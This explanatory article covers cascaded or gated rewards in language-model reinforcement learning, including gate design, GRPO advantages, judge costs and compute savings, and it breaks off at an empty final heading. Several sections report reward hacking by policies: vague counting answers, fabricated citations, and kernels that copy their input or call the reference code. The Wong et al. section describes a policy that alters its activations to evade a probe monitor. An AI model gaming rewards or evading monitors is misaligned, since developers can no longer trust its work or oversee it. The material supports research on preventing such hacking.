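# Cascaded rewards: cheap checks before expensive judges in the training of language models

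## How a language model is trained on rewards from rules and from judges

A staged reward (also called "cascaded", "gated" or "hierarchical" in the literature) scores a language model's outputs during training in ordered steps, starting with those that take little compute. First, a short program, called the gate, tests whether an output parses, compiles or matches a known answer. If the output passes, a scorer that takes more compute, called the judge, grades it. The judge is usually a second language model. If the output fails, it gets zero or some fixed low reward, and the judge's grade is either ignored or never produced.

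Developers build a reward like this for two reasons. One is to save money by not calling the judge on hopeless outputs. The other is to stop a model from earning reward for wrong outputs that the judge would score highly, and for that purpose the gate usually tests correctness. Most published experiments are about the second purpose and only a few are about the first, so results for one kind of gate may not apply to the other.

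Reinforcement learning, which uses these rewards, comes late in a language model's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not train it to follow instructions. Then they fine-tune it on example answers. In both stages, the model learns by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

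### The training loop

Suppose a language model, called the policy, is being trained to answer questions with short, cited reports. The policy receives a question as its prompt and writes several reports, which differ because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns. Each report is a candidate, or rollout, and the candidates for one prompt form a group. A scorer gives each candidate a number, called its reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters based on these rewards, then repeats the process with new prompts.

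Training a language model can require millions of rewards. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 candidates per question, or 512 candidates per step. Each of the roughly 5.3 million candidates needed a reward.

That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. This type of algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to distinguish good results from ordinary ones. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to provide the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy. GRPO needs no second network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

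For a candidate with reward rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

The update makes a candidate's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. When the reward covers the whole candidate, every token gets the same advantage, including those in a bad paragraph of a good report. Other terms limit how far the policy moves in one update and how far it drifts from a reference copy.

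If four reports receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training pushes the policy toward the third report and away from the second, although both are close to the average. If all four had scored 0.8, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal, however good the reports were, because advantages depend only on differences within the group.

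Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group of rewards the same spread, however small the original gaps. If the four rewards are 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the gaps are a twentieth of what they were, but the advantages are exactly the same as before. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. When rewards are 0 or 1, questions that nearly all candidates get right, or nearly all get wrong, have a small spread and therefore a large weight in the update. Their variant of GRPO leaves the division out. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also omits it from the objective for training on agent tasks and only subtracts the group mean. The choice matters when a judge supplies the rewards, because a difference of 0.01 between two reports may be only noise in the grading, and the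 division can make it affect the update as much as a large difference would.

### Rules and judges

A rule-based check is an ordinary program. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on such checks alone. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A further check rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags. These checks take little compute and always return the same result for the same output, and anyone can read a check's code to find out why an output failed.

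Rules are also narrow. A rule covers only what someone wrote down in advance, and even a simple one is right only for some tasks. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two earlier models from the same company that take images as well as text, illustrates this with "43" and "43.0", which are the same answer to a sum but different transcriptions of what is printed in a picture.

Developers use judges to grade qualities they have no rule for, such as whether a report is well argued. Judges come in two main forms. One is a reward model, a network trained on examples of better and worse answers to turn an answer into a single number. DeepSeek-AI built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, using another language model to supply the preferences. The other is a general language model instructed to grade answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.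 For DeepSeek-V4, the company stopped using conventional reward models. It kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and had the policy itself grade the rest using rubrics.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns a rubric into a reward for a task almost identical to the one described above. It trains a policy of 8 billion parameters to search a collection of documents and write cited research reports. A judge scores each report with a whole number from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Dividing by 4 puts each score between 0 and 1, and the average of these scores, weighted by the importance of each criterion, is the rubric reward. If a report gets 4 on a criterion of weight 1 and 2 on a criterion of weight 0.5, the reward is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.83.

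GLM-5's developers use all three types of scorer together and acknowledge the faults of each. Rules are precise but can check only what can be expressed deterministically. Reward models give steady signals and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Language-model judges are less easily exploited this way, but their scores vary more from one grading to the next.

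Judges also cost money, and the amount varies widely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of grading answers to medical questions against rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, grading one criterion per call, used 11.6 calls and about 21,000 tokens per answer and cost $133.20 per thousand answers. Gemma 4 26B, a small model with freely available weights, graded up to three criteria per call and cost $0.45 per thousand answers. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, not the number of tokens. At those rates, grading as many candidates as R1-Zero produced would cost about $700,000 with Claude and about $2,400 with Gemma, compared with the $202,000 that DeepSeek-AI reported for the entire R1-Zero run.

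A more expensive judge also does not reliably train a better policy. Plesner and colleagues trained policies with a range of judges and had three frontier models, which were too expensive to use in training, grade the results. On the full medical test, a policy with 8 billion parameters scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, one of the expensive candidates. Judge quality still matters, because training with a judge that agreed poorly with the frontier models left the smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, well below its starting score. The case for adding a gate only to save money is weaker when a good cheap judge is available, because there is much less to save.

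### Reward hacking

A judge's grade only approximates what the developers want, but training strongly optimizes the policy for that grade. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In pilot experiments for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, after more than 500 rounds of training, the policy had learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some language-model judges gave this answer high marks, possibly because it contains no false statement. A program that compared the answer with the correct count would have given it no reward.

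DeepSeek-AI recorded a less obvious failure while training against its helpfulness reward model, in which the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. For this reason, the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Rubrics do not remove the problem. In the medical and science experiments of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), policies learned to satisfy the judge used in training without writing better responses, according to a stronger judge.

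The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever they apply because they resist manipulation. In a cited report, though, rules can check only part of what matters. A program can establish that every source in the reference list exists, but it would also pass a list of real sources attached to a page of nonsense. A judge would notice the nonsense but may well miss an invented reference, which looks just like a real one until somebody looks it up.

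Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to models at different stages of training and found that fabrication of references rose from 4.8% in models trained only on text prediction to 56.7% in those with later training. Asking for citations made the later models fabricate much more. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the later models' output 86% of the time, essentially because they cited more. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward hacking caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because plain obedience to a request for sources would explain the same results and the study did not vary the reward during training. Whatever the cause, a scorer that counts references without checking them will reward fabrication.

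### The running example

The reward for the report-writing policy can now have three stages. In stage 1, a parser checks that the output has a body and a reference list in the required format. Stage 2 looks up every cited source in a catalogue and fails the report if any source does not exist. In stage 3, a language-model judge scores the report's quality from 0 to 1. A report that fails stage 1 or stage 2 gets a reward of 0, and the judge never runs. If the report passes both, its reward is the judge's score. The first two stages do not test whether the report is correct, but they reduce how often the judge runs and prevent the policy from earning reward by citing sources that do not exist.

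Stage 2 takes more work than it seems to because, as Naboulsi points out, checking whether a reference exists means searching the whole published literature, which no self-contained test can do. One solution is to let the policy cite only from a fixed store, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that trains a policy to write research reports. Each source has an identifier, and part of the reward is the share of cited identifiers that are in the store. A language-model judge does the harder job of checking whether the sources support the claims. A report with nine valid identifiers out of ten would score 0.9 on DR Tulu's identifier check, but would get a total reward of 0 in the running example.

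Rules and a judge are commonly combined by adding their scores in a weighted sum. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, gives the judge nine times the weight of the rule and uses the rule as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric judge a weight of 0.5, format 0.2, citation quality 0.2 and use of the search tool 0.1.

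Suppose two reports have perfect format and full marks for searching. One is fluent, with a rubric score of 0.9, but its citations score 0. The other is plainer, with a rubric score of 0.5 and flawless citations. The sum gives each report a total of 0.75, so the policy has no reason to prefer honest citation to fluent writing. Under the staged reward, if the worthless citations are invented and the judge's scores are unchanged, the fluent report gets 0 and the plainer one gets 0.5.

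## How a staged reward is put together

In its simplest form, the staged reward for a candidate y is a gate multiplied by a judge's score:

R(y) = g(y) × J(y)

The gate g(y) is 1 if the candidate passes the check and 0 if it fails, and J(y) is the judge's score, here between 0 and 1. In the running example, a report that passes both checks and gets 0.8 from the judge receives a reward of 0.8. If one of its ten sources is invented, the reward is 0, the same as for an empty page.

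The formula is the same regardless of what the gate tests and whether it is meant to save judge calls or prevent reward hacking. Most of the designs below gate on correctness or signs of cheating, and a few gate on format alone.

A hard gate can only be 0 or 1, while a soft gate can also take values in between, so it can lower the judge's score without setting it to zero. If g(y) is the share of sources that exist, the report with one invented source out of ten gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reward now rises with each invented source the policy corrects, whereas under the hard gate it rises only when the last one is corrected. However, 0.72 is more than a report with no invented sources would get if its quality score were 0.7.

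### Products, accumulated credit and thresholds

Developers have combined stages in several other ways. The table applies five designs to two reports. Both reports parse and would get 0.8 from the judge, but one of the second report's ten sources is invented. F is 1 if the report parses, c is the share of its sources that exist, and g is 1 only if the report parses and c is 1.

| Design | Reward | All ten sources exist | One source invented |
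|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | g × J | 0.80 | 0 |
| Soft gate | c × J | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Product plus a format term | 0.9 × (g × J) + 0.1 × F | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Accumulated credit | 0.1 × F + 0.2 × g + 0.7 × (g × J) | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | J if c ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The product with a format term comes from Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, who use it with three factors. They train a model that takes images and text to decide whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, to reason if it does, and then to answer. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the judge, their reward is

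R = 0.9 × (D × T × A) + 0.1 × F

D is 1 if the policy decided correctly whether to reason, and 0 otherwise. A is the score for the correctness of the answer, and F is the score for format. T is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts on the reasoning: whether its logic is sound, its facts are right, and the answer follows from it. If a policy skips the reasoning on a hard question and guesses the right answer, D is 0 and the reward is at most 0.1.

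Shu and colleagues describe the product as a "logical AND gate". That fits D, but T can lower the reward without reducing it to zero. If one of the three verdicts on the reasoning is negative and everything else is right, T is 2/3 and the reward is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The format term is added outside the product, so bad formatting lowers the reward by 0.1 and doesn't affect the rest. In their tests, training with the product produced a better policy than training with a plain average of the same three scores.

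Multiplying graded scores also shrinks the reward quickly. If the running example had separate scores for how well the sources support the claims, how complete the report is and how well it is written, a report with 0.8 on each would get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This does little harm under GRPO, because each candidate's reward is compared only with others in its group. But if the developer adds a fixed bonus to the product, the bonus becomes a larger part of the total.

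With accumulated credit, a candidate keeps what it earned at each stage it passed, even if it fails later. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, a response in the required format first earns 0.1 and then goes on to further grading. This partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no candidate in a group passes every stage.

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with more steps. Its model, iCoder, writes hardware designs and GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. An AI agent worked out the details of the training, including the rewards, within limits that the researchers set. A kernel gets 0.05 if it fails to compile, 0.2 if it compiles but computes the wrong result, 0.5 if it is correct, and 1 if it is correct and more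 than 1.05 times as fast as the reference.

A kernel must first pass a gate that checks for cheating. In a pilot run, the policy had collected reward with kernels that called the reference software to do the work or only copied their input to their output. A kernel caught doing this now gets 0, which is less than the 0.05 for code that does not compile. Yang and colleagues chose this over a deduction because the policy would still have an incentive to cheat if cheating earned more than an honest failure. The gate also had to fit the task, because some kernel tasks allow the policy to replace only part of a computation. When the agent applied the rule against calling the reference software to those tasks, it rejected legitimate solutions that were faster than the reference.

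The threshold design makes one reward conditional on another. The hard gate is the special case where the threshold is 1. Lowering it to 0.9 allows for an occasional error in the catalogue, but also lets a policy with ten sources invent one without penalty.

The condition can also be reversed, so that a cheap reward counts only when an expensive one is high enough. Suppose the developer wants short reports and adds a brevity bonus of up to 0.2. An empty report would earn the full bonus. If the bonus counts only when the judge's score is at least 0.6, an empty report that the judge scores at 0.1 gets 0.1, while a good report with a score of 0.8 and half the bonus gets 0.9. Yang and colleagues used a condition like this in an earlier stage of iCoder's training, in which a kernel's speed counted only if its output was correct.

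### Skipping the judge or discarding its score

When a hard gate is 0, the judge's score has no effect on the reward. A developer can therefore call the judge only on candidates that pass the gate, or call it on every candidate and multiply the failures' scores by zero. Both methods give the same rewards, and so the same advantages and policy updates, but the first saves money by making fewer judge calls. With 512 candidates per step, as in the training of R1-Zero, and a pass rate of one half, it makes 256 judge calls per step instead of 512.

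The formula in a paper does not show whether the developers skipped later checks once an early one failed. *Magistral* states that a response that fails the format check gets 0 and "will not be graded further". In SAIL-RL, Shu and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score both the decision to reason and the reasoning itself. The reward is a product that becomes zero if the answer is wrong, so checking the answer first would make many of the calls to Gemini unnecessary. However, they present the product as a defence against reward hacking and report no saving from it.

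Running the judge on reports that fail the gate can be useful even if their scores are discarded. The gate and the judge can then run at the same time, which shortens each training step if the gate is slow, as a catalogue lookup may be. The discarded scores also show which rejected reports the judge rated highly, so a person can check those for false rejections. A compromise that needs fewer judge calls is to score only a small random sample of the failures and keep those scores out of the reward.

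Skipping and discarding are not equivalent if the judge grades reports by comparing them with each other, because removing the failures from the comparison can change the grades of the remaining reports.

A soft gate lets the developer skip the judge only when the gate's value is exactly 0. The judge also has to run on failures if they keep some of its score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) anchors a reward model's graded scores to a rule's verdict on correctness, so that the policy gets finer feedback than right or wrong. In the running example, a developer could do something similar by rescaling the judge's scores to 0–0.2 for failed reports and 0.8–1 for passing ones. No failed report could then outrank a passing one, and better failures would still earn more than worse ones, but the judge would have to grade the failed reports too.

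### Accepting by rule and judging the rejections

The gates so far rely on a rule's rejections, but for answers to mathematics problems, a rule is much more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used answer-checking programs and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The programs also rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, because the policy had written them in a form that the rules did not cover. In a simple case from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, one program rejected "f(x) = 2x", the exact reference answer, because the response had put it in a box.

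A reverse cascade suits this pattern of errors. If the rule accepts an answer, it gets full reward at once, and the judge re-examines only the answers that the rule rejected:

R(y) = 1 if the rule accepts y, otherwise J(y)

Here J(y) is usually a verdict of 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues built a reverse cascade with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the judge. On a fixed set of answers, the cascade accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct ones than the rule alone did, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. They then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on each reward. The policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the cascade and 55.0 with the rule, but training with the cascade took 25.7% longer.

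*TinyV* (2025) reports a much lower overhead of 6%, also with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters. Much of the difference is probably because that judge outputs only "True" or "False", while the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment writes out its reasoning first. A version of TinyV that reasoned before its verdict was too slow to be practical.

TinyV raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter policy from 51.8 to 54.5, but nearly all of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three, which are standard benchmarks, the average rose only from 49.5 to 49.7. A second policy, already specialised in mathematics, improved by 1.6 points on those three. The scores on the standard benchmarks come from the same rule that TinyV is meant to correct, so they may miss some real improvement.

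With an ordinary gate, judge calls increase as the policy improves, because more candidates pass. In a reverse cascade, they are most frequent at the start of training, when the rule rejects the most candidates, and become rarer as the policy improves.

Sending the answers that the rule rejects to a judge also gives up the protection that a correctness gate offers against reward hacking, because a wrong answer earns full reward if the judge mistakenly accepts it. Huang and colleagues saw policies exploit some of the judges they had fine-tuned to check answers, even though those judges had done better on the fixed set.

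This danger is smaller when the scores serve only to evaluate a finished model, because no training pushes the model toward the judge's mistakes. Evaluators use the reverse cascade. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) checks answers with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and sends those that fail or give no clear result to Claude Opus 5. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses a similar method, but its prompt also tells the judge that the automated checker marked the answer incorrect. This may bias the judge's verdict, and the prompt would work just as well without that sentence.

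Both orders can work together in the running example. Suppose a report cites ten real sources but misspells one title, so only nine match entries in the catalogue. The ordinary gate gives the report 0. A small language model could instead compare the unmatched reference with the closest entries and accept it as a misspelling. The report would then go to the quality judge and receive its score of 0.8.

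### What a failed candidate receives

Under GRPO, a reward of zero usually discourages the candidate, because it is below the group's average. Suppose three reports pass the gate and get 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a fourth fails. The table gives the advantages under four ways of treating the failed report, using the same formula as before.

| Treatment of the fourth report | Report with 0.4 | Report with 0.6 | Report with 0.8 | Fourth report |
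|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 | −1.52 |
| Reward of −1 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | −1.70 |
| The others' average, 0.6 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Exclusion from the group | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | none |

Lowering the fourth report's reward from 0 to −1 barely changes its own advantage but moves the other three advantages closer together, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which a large penalty inflates. The weakest of those three, which got 0.4, also changes from slightly discouraged to encouraged. Without the division, as in GLM-5's training on agent tasks, the fourth report's advantage would go from −0.45 to −1.2 and the gaps between the others would stay at 0.2.

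Negative rewards are still fairly common. *MENLO* (2025) trains a policy to grade pairs of responses in 47 languages on how natural they sound to native speakers. The reward can reach 3, with 1 subtracted if the policy's grades are missing or invalid and 0.2 subtracted for a formatting error. These are deductions rather than gates, because an output with perfect grades and a formatting error still gets 2.8. In the earlier stage of iCoder's training, Yang and colleagues gave kernels −1 if they failed to compile and −0.5 if they ran but produced the wrong result. These values rank a wrong result above a failure to compile, whereas giving both a 0 would treat them the same.

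### Candidates without a verdict

Sometimes a candidate has no score because the scoring system broke. For example, the catalogue may be offline or a compiler may crash. If the candidate is given a reward of 0, the policy learns to avoid whatever it wrote at the time. Yang and colleagues point out that when the faults cluster in one family of tasks, training penalises that whole family, and the developers cannot tell a broken checker from a model that is bad at the task.

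For hardware designs, iCoder's reward has three values. It is 1 if the official test program explicitly confirms that the design behaves correctly, 0 if the design is tested and fails, and −1 if there is still no verdict after a retry. The −1 is only a code, and the update never uses it as a reward.

The rule for awarding the 1 is fail-closed, meaning anything short of an explicit pass counts as a failure unless the testing system is at fault. Yang and colleagues adopted it after finding that a test program could stop early without reporting anything. The scoring code had counted a missing error message as success, so it rewarded designs whose tests had never finished.

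A fail-closed rule needs a careful definition of a system fault, or the policy could get its own failures excused as system faults. Yang and colleagues use a closed list of faults. Only these lead to a retry and possibly to the −1, and every other failure counts against the candidate. One fault they found was a test program that tried to open a missing file before it reached the policy's design. Another was the wrong version of a simulator, which supported different language features.

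The training algorithm then masks the candidates marked −1, meaning it leaves them out of the group. It computes the mean and standard deviation without them, sets their advantage to zero, and averages the loss over only the remaining candidates. A group with fewer than two candidates left contributes nothing to the update.

The table above shows why the alternatives are worse. If the fourth report has no verdict because the catalogue was offline, a reward of 0 or −1 strongly discourages a report that may be excellent. Filling in the average of the others gives the fourth report an advantage of zero, but the extra value in the middle makes the spread look smaller than it is, so the other reports' advantages grow from 1.22 to 1.41 in size without any new information.

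Some developers also mask failures that the policy itself causes. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a language model to grade answers against a rubric, with a second pass that scores the grading. A format gate requires one readable yes-or-no decision per criterion and rejects outputs that contain markers reserved for the second pass, such as a forged final score. Outputs that fail get a reward of 0, but training also masks them, so the 0 does not affect the group's statistics. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages forged scores.

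Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, did the same with missing answers. They trained a model to read a transcript and state the probability, from 0 to 100, that it contains reward hacking. If a program could not find a probability in the output, the output got an advantage of zero, so it was "neither rewarded nor penalized". On a held-out source of transcripts, the share of outputs with a readable probability still rose from 61% to 67.5%, which left nearly a third unusable. Over the same period, the share that hit the length limit fell from 42% to 34%, which is enough to account for the improvement. Quan and colleagues did not test a penalty, so their experiment cannot show whether one would have fixed the format faster.

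### Penalising or dropping flagged candidates

The choice between a low reward and exclusion also arises when the gate checks for cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the policy redefine the function that ran the tests. A monitor served as the gate and looked for outputs that exploited the loophole. It took more compute than the tests that supplied the main reward, whereas a gate usually takes less. Some runs used a language-model judge as the monitor, and others used a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

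Passing the tests earned 3 points and compiling earned 0.5. In the standard penalty runs, a flagged output lost 3 points. The other runs, which the paper calls screening, excluded flagged outputs from both the advantage calculation and the part of the loss that reinforces or discourages outputs.

The two treatments give the policy different incentives to stop cheating. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the cheats. Under the penalty, a caught cheat keeps 0.5 and an uncaught one gets 3.5, for an average of 0.8. That is less than the average of about 1.25 that Wong and colleagues estimate for an honest attempt. Under dropping, caught cheats are discarded without lowering any average, so the policy loses nothing when it is caught, and the 10% that slip through still get 3.5.

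Penalties, however, teach the policy what the monitor reacts to. Wong and colleagues found that when the monitor was a probe, penalties led the policy to shift its internal activations so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. Dropping prevented this shift completely, although in some runs the policy still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge, and they recommend it over penalties only for probes.

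That advice did not always hold. In a second task, writing short biographies without inventing facts, when a probe was the monitor, dropping did slightly worse than a penalty. A heavier penalty also carries a risk. Across the programming runs, monitors with more influence on the reward suppressed cheating better, but when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers.

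Dropping flagged candidates also shrinks their groups and leaves more groups with no differences in reward to learn from. If a monitor flags most outputs, the policy learns from a small, unrepresentative sample, in which a few undetected cheats can strongly influence training.

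## How much judging the gate saves

A gate saves money if its own checks cost less than the judge calls they prevent. In the running example, every report goes through the parser, which costs c₁ per report. A share p₁ of the reports pass, and only these go on to the catalogue lookup, which costs c₂. A share p₂ of the reports that reach the lookup pass it, and the judge grades each of them at a cost of c₃. The expected cost of scoring one report is therefore

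C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

The product p₁p₂ is the overall pass rate. The formula holds even if badly formatted reports are more likely to cite invented sources, because p₂ is measured only on reports that have passed the parser.

Suppose each training step generates 16 reports for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 reports in total, and each judge call costs $0.002. Without a gate, judging costs $16.38 per step. If 60% of the reports parse and half of those cite only real sources, 30% pass the gate and judging costs $4.92. If 90% pass, it costs $14.75.

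These figures leave out the cost of the gate. Parsing costs almost nothing, but looking up ten sources might cost $0.0001 per report. When nearly every report parses, the lookups cost $0.82 per step and save money only if more than 5% of reports fail. With a cheaper judge, that threshold rises, reaching 22% at the $0.45 per thousand answers that Plesner and colleagues reported for Gemma 4 26B. With Claude Opus 4.6, at $133.20 per thousand, an ungated step would cost about $1,091, and a gate with a 30% pass rate would save $764 of it.

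When two checks fail candidates independently, the one that costs less per candidate it rejects should come first, even if it costs more to run. If c is a check's cost per candidate and p is the fraction of candidates it passes, running A first costs c_A + p_A·c_B and running B first costs c_B + p_B·c_A. A should therefore come first if c_A/(1 − p_A) is smaller than c_B/(1 − p_B). For instance, a check that costs $0.00001 and rejects 1% of candidates should come after one that costs $0.0001 and rejects half of them. In the running example, the parser has to come first because the lookup needs a reference list that the parser reads.

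### Savings over a training run

The gate saves the most judging while the policy still often fails it. The table uses the same 8,192 reports and judge price of $0.002.

| Overall pass rate | Judge calls per step | Judge cost per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,458 | $4.92 | 70% |
| 60% | 4,915 | $9.83 | 40% |
| 90% | 7,373 | $14.75 | 10% |
| No gate | 8,192 | $16.38 | none |

Because training rewards passing, the pass rate normally rises. If it climbs steadily from 30% to 90% over 1,000 steps, the gate saves 40% of the total judge cost, or about $6,550, more than two thirds of it in the first half of the run. If the policy reaches 90% within the first 100 steps and stays there, the gate saves only 13%. A format check that the policy soon learns to pass therefore saves few judge calls for most of a long run, but a correctness gate can keep saving them if the problems stay hard.

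Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DistRS*, observed this rise in computation in a run that trained a model to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs, with 50 steps of 2,048 candidates each. The reward first checked the text of each candidate, then compiled the code on CPUs, and ran it on a GPU only if it compiled. As the policy learned to write valid code, fewer candidates failed the early stages, and scoring took more CPU and GPU time per step. The number of kernels that compiled but then crashed or gave wrong results rose at first and later fell. Zhu, Han and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever candidates must pass earlier stages to reach later ones.

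Their reward has no language-model judge, and its gate is unavoidable because code that does not compile cannot run. Scoring can still be expensive. In some of the tasks they describe, it occupies hundreds of thousands of processors and costs about as much as the training itself.

### Why fewer calls may not make a step faster

The update cannot start until every candidate in the batch has a reward, so the length of a step depends on the last candidate to finish. If no candidate has to queue, scoring ends at

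T = maxᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ)

where rᵢ is the time at which the policy finishes writing candidate i, and sᵢⱼ is how long stage j takes to score it.

A gate can remove most judge calls without shortening the training step, and it can even lengthen it. Suppose the policy finishes three reports after 100, 110 and 120 seconds and a fourth after 300 seconds. The judge takes 20 seconds per report and starts on each one as soon as it is written, so scoring ends at 320 seconds. If the gate rejects the first three reports, it removes three quarters of the judge calls but doesn't change when scoring ends. If the gate's lookup takes 5 seconds and the judge waits for the result, scoring ends at 325 seconds.

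Because only the last candidate is urgent, Zhu, Han and colleagues let the others wait for a free processor, which allows several training runs to share processors. In a test with six simultaneous runs, their system used 3.79 times less GPU time than a system that gave each run enough machines to avoid any queue. It delayed each step by an average of 0.62 seconds, when a full step took more than 600 seconds. This saving comes from scheduling and sharing, so a developer could get it with or without a gate.

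Making fewer judge calls shortens the training step when the judge's speed is the limit. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 that could process 200 requests per minute. At that rate, 8,192 judge calls would take 41 minutes. If the gate passed 30% of them, the remaining 2,458 calls would take about 12 minutes.

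The possible gain also depends on how much of each training step goes to scoring. In the two runs that *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) timed, generating candidates took 65–72% of each step. Eliminating everything else, including the update, would have made those steps at most about 1.5 times as fast. In *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications for programs, scoring took the largest part of the step instead.

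### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have counted the judge calls that a gate saves during training. Developers add most gates to prevent reward hacking, so they have little reason to count calls. Some gates save no judge calls. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) trains a policy to use tools and has a 120-billion-parameter language model judge its summaries. If the policy leaves out a required tool call, a rule overrides the reward to stop the policy from earning reward for an answer without tool support, but the judge still grades the summary.

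The closest measurement is in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), whose gate has both purposes. Its method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), trains a policy on mathematics problems and gives correct solutions a bonus for resembling an expert's solution. A program first checks the final answer, and GAR does no further scoring if the answer is wrong.

For each correct solution, GAR runs the text back through the policy and calculates how the inputs to the policy's last layer would have to change to make that text more probable. It multiplies these changes by the inputs and averages the results over the text to get one vector. It does the same for the expert's solution, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A correct solution earns 1 point, plus half the amount by which its similarity exceeds the average for the correct solutions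 in its group. A correct solution below that average still earns 1 point.

This extra scoring made each step 8.3% longer for an 8-billion-parameter policy. On a test of 400 olympiad problems, the policy solved 8.1% at the first attempt, compared with 7.0% after training on correctness alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained on similarity alone, the policy did much worse than with ordinary GRPO.

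Zheng and colleagues did not time a version that scored every candidate, so the gate's saving can't be determined from the 8.3% alone. They also limited the added time by using only the last layer and computing the expert's vector once per group. They state that 40–70% of candidates typically fail early in training. If 30–60% passed during the timed steps, and the added time were proportional to the number of candidates scored, scoring them all would have added roughly 14–28%. This probably overstates the saving, because part of the added time is spent processing the expert's solution, which GAR must do for any group with a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues expect the saving to shrink as more candidates pass, although shorter solutions later in training may partly offset this.

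GAR's scorer also uses the policy's own network rather than a second model, so it is not a judge in the usual sense. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning would use more compute per candidate, so the same gate would save more.

In the reverse cascade, the judge checks only the answers that a rule rejects. If the rule accepts a share p of answers, the judge adds an average of (1 − p)c₃ per candidate instead of p·c₃. The two orders make the same number of judge calls when p is one half. *TinyV* trained on problems that other models rarely solved, so the rule probably rejected many answers and the judge ran often. The overhead still stayed low, so using little compute per call can matter more than making few calls.

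### Judging fewer criteria

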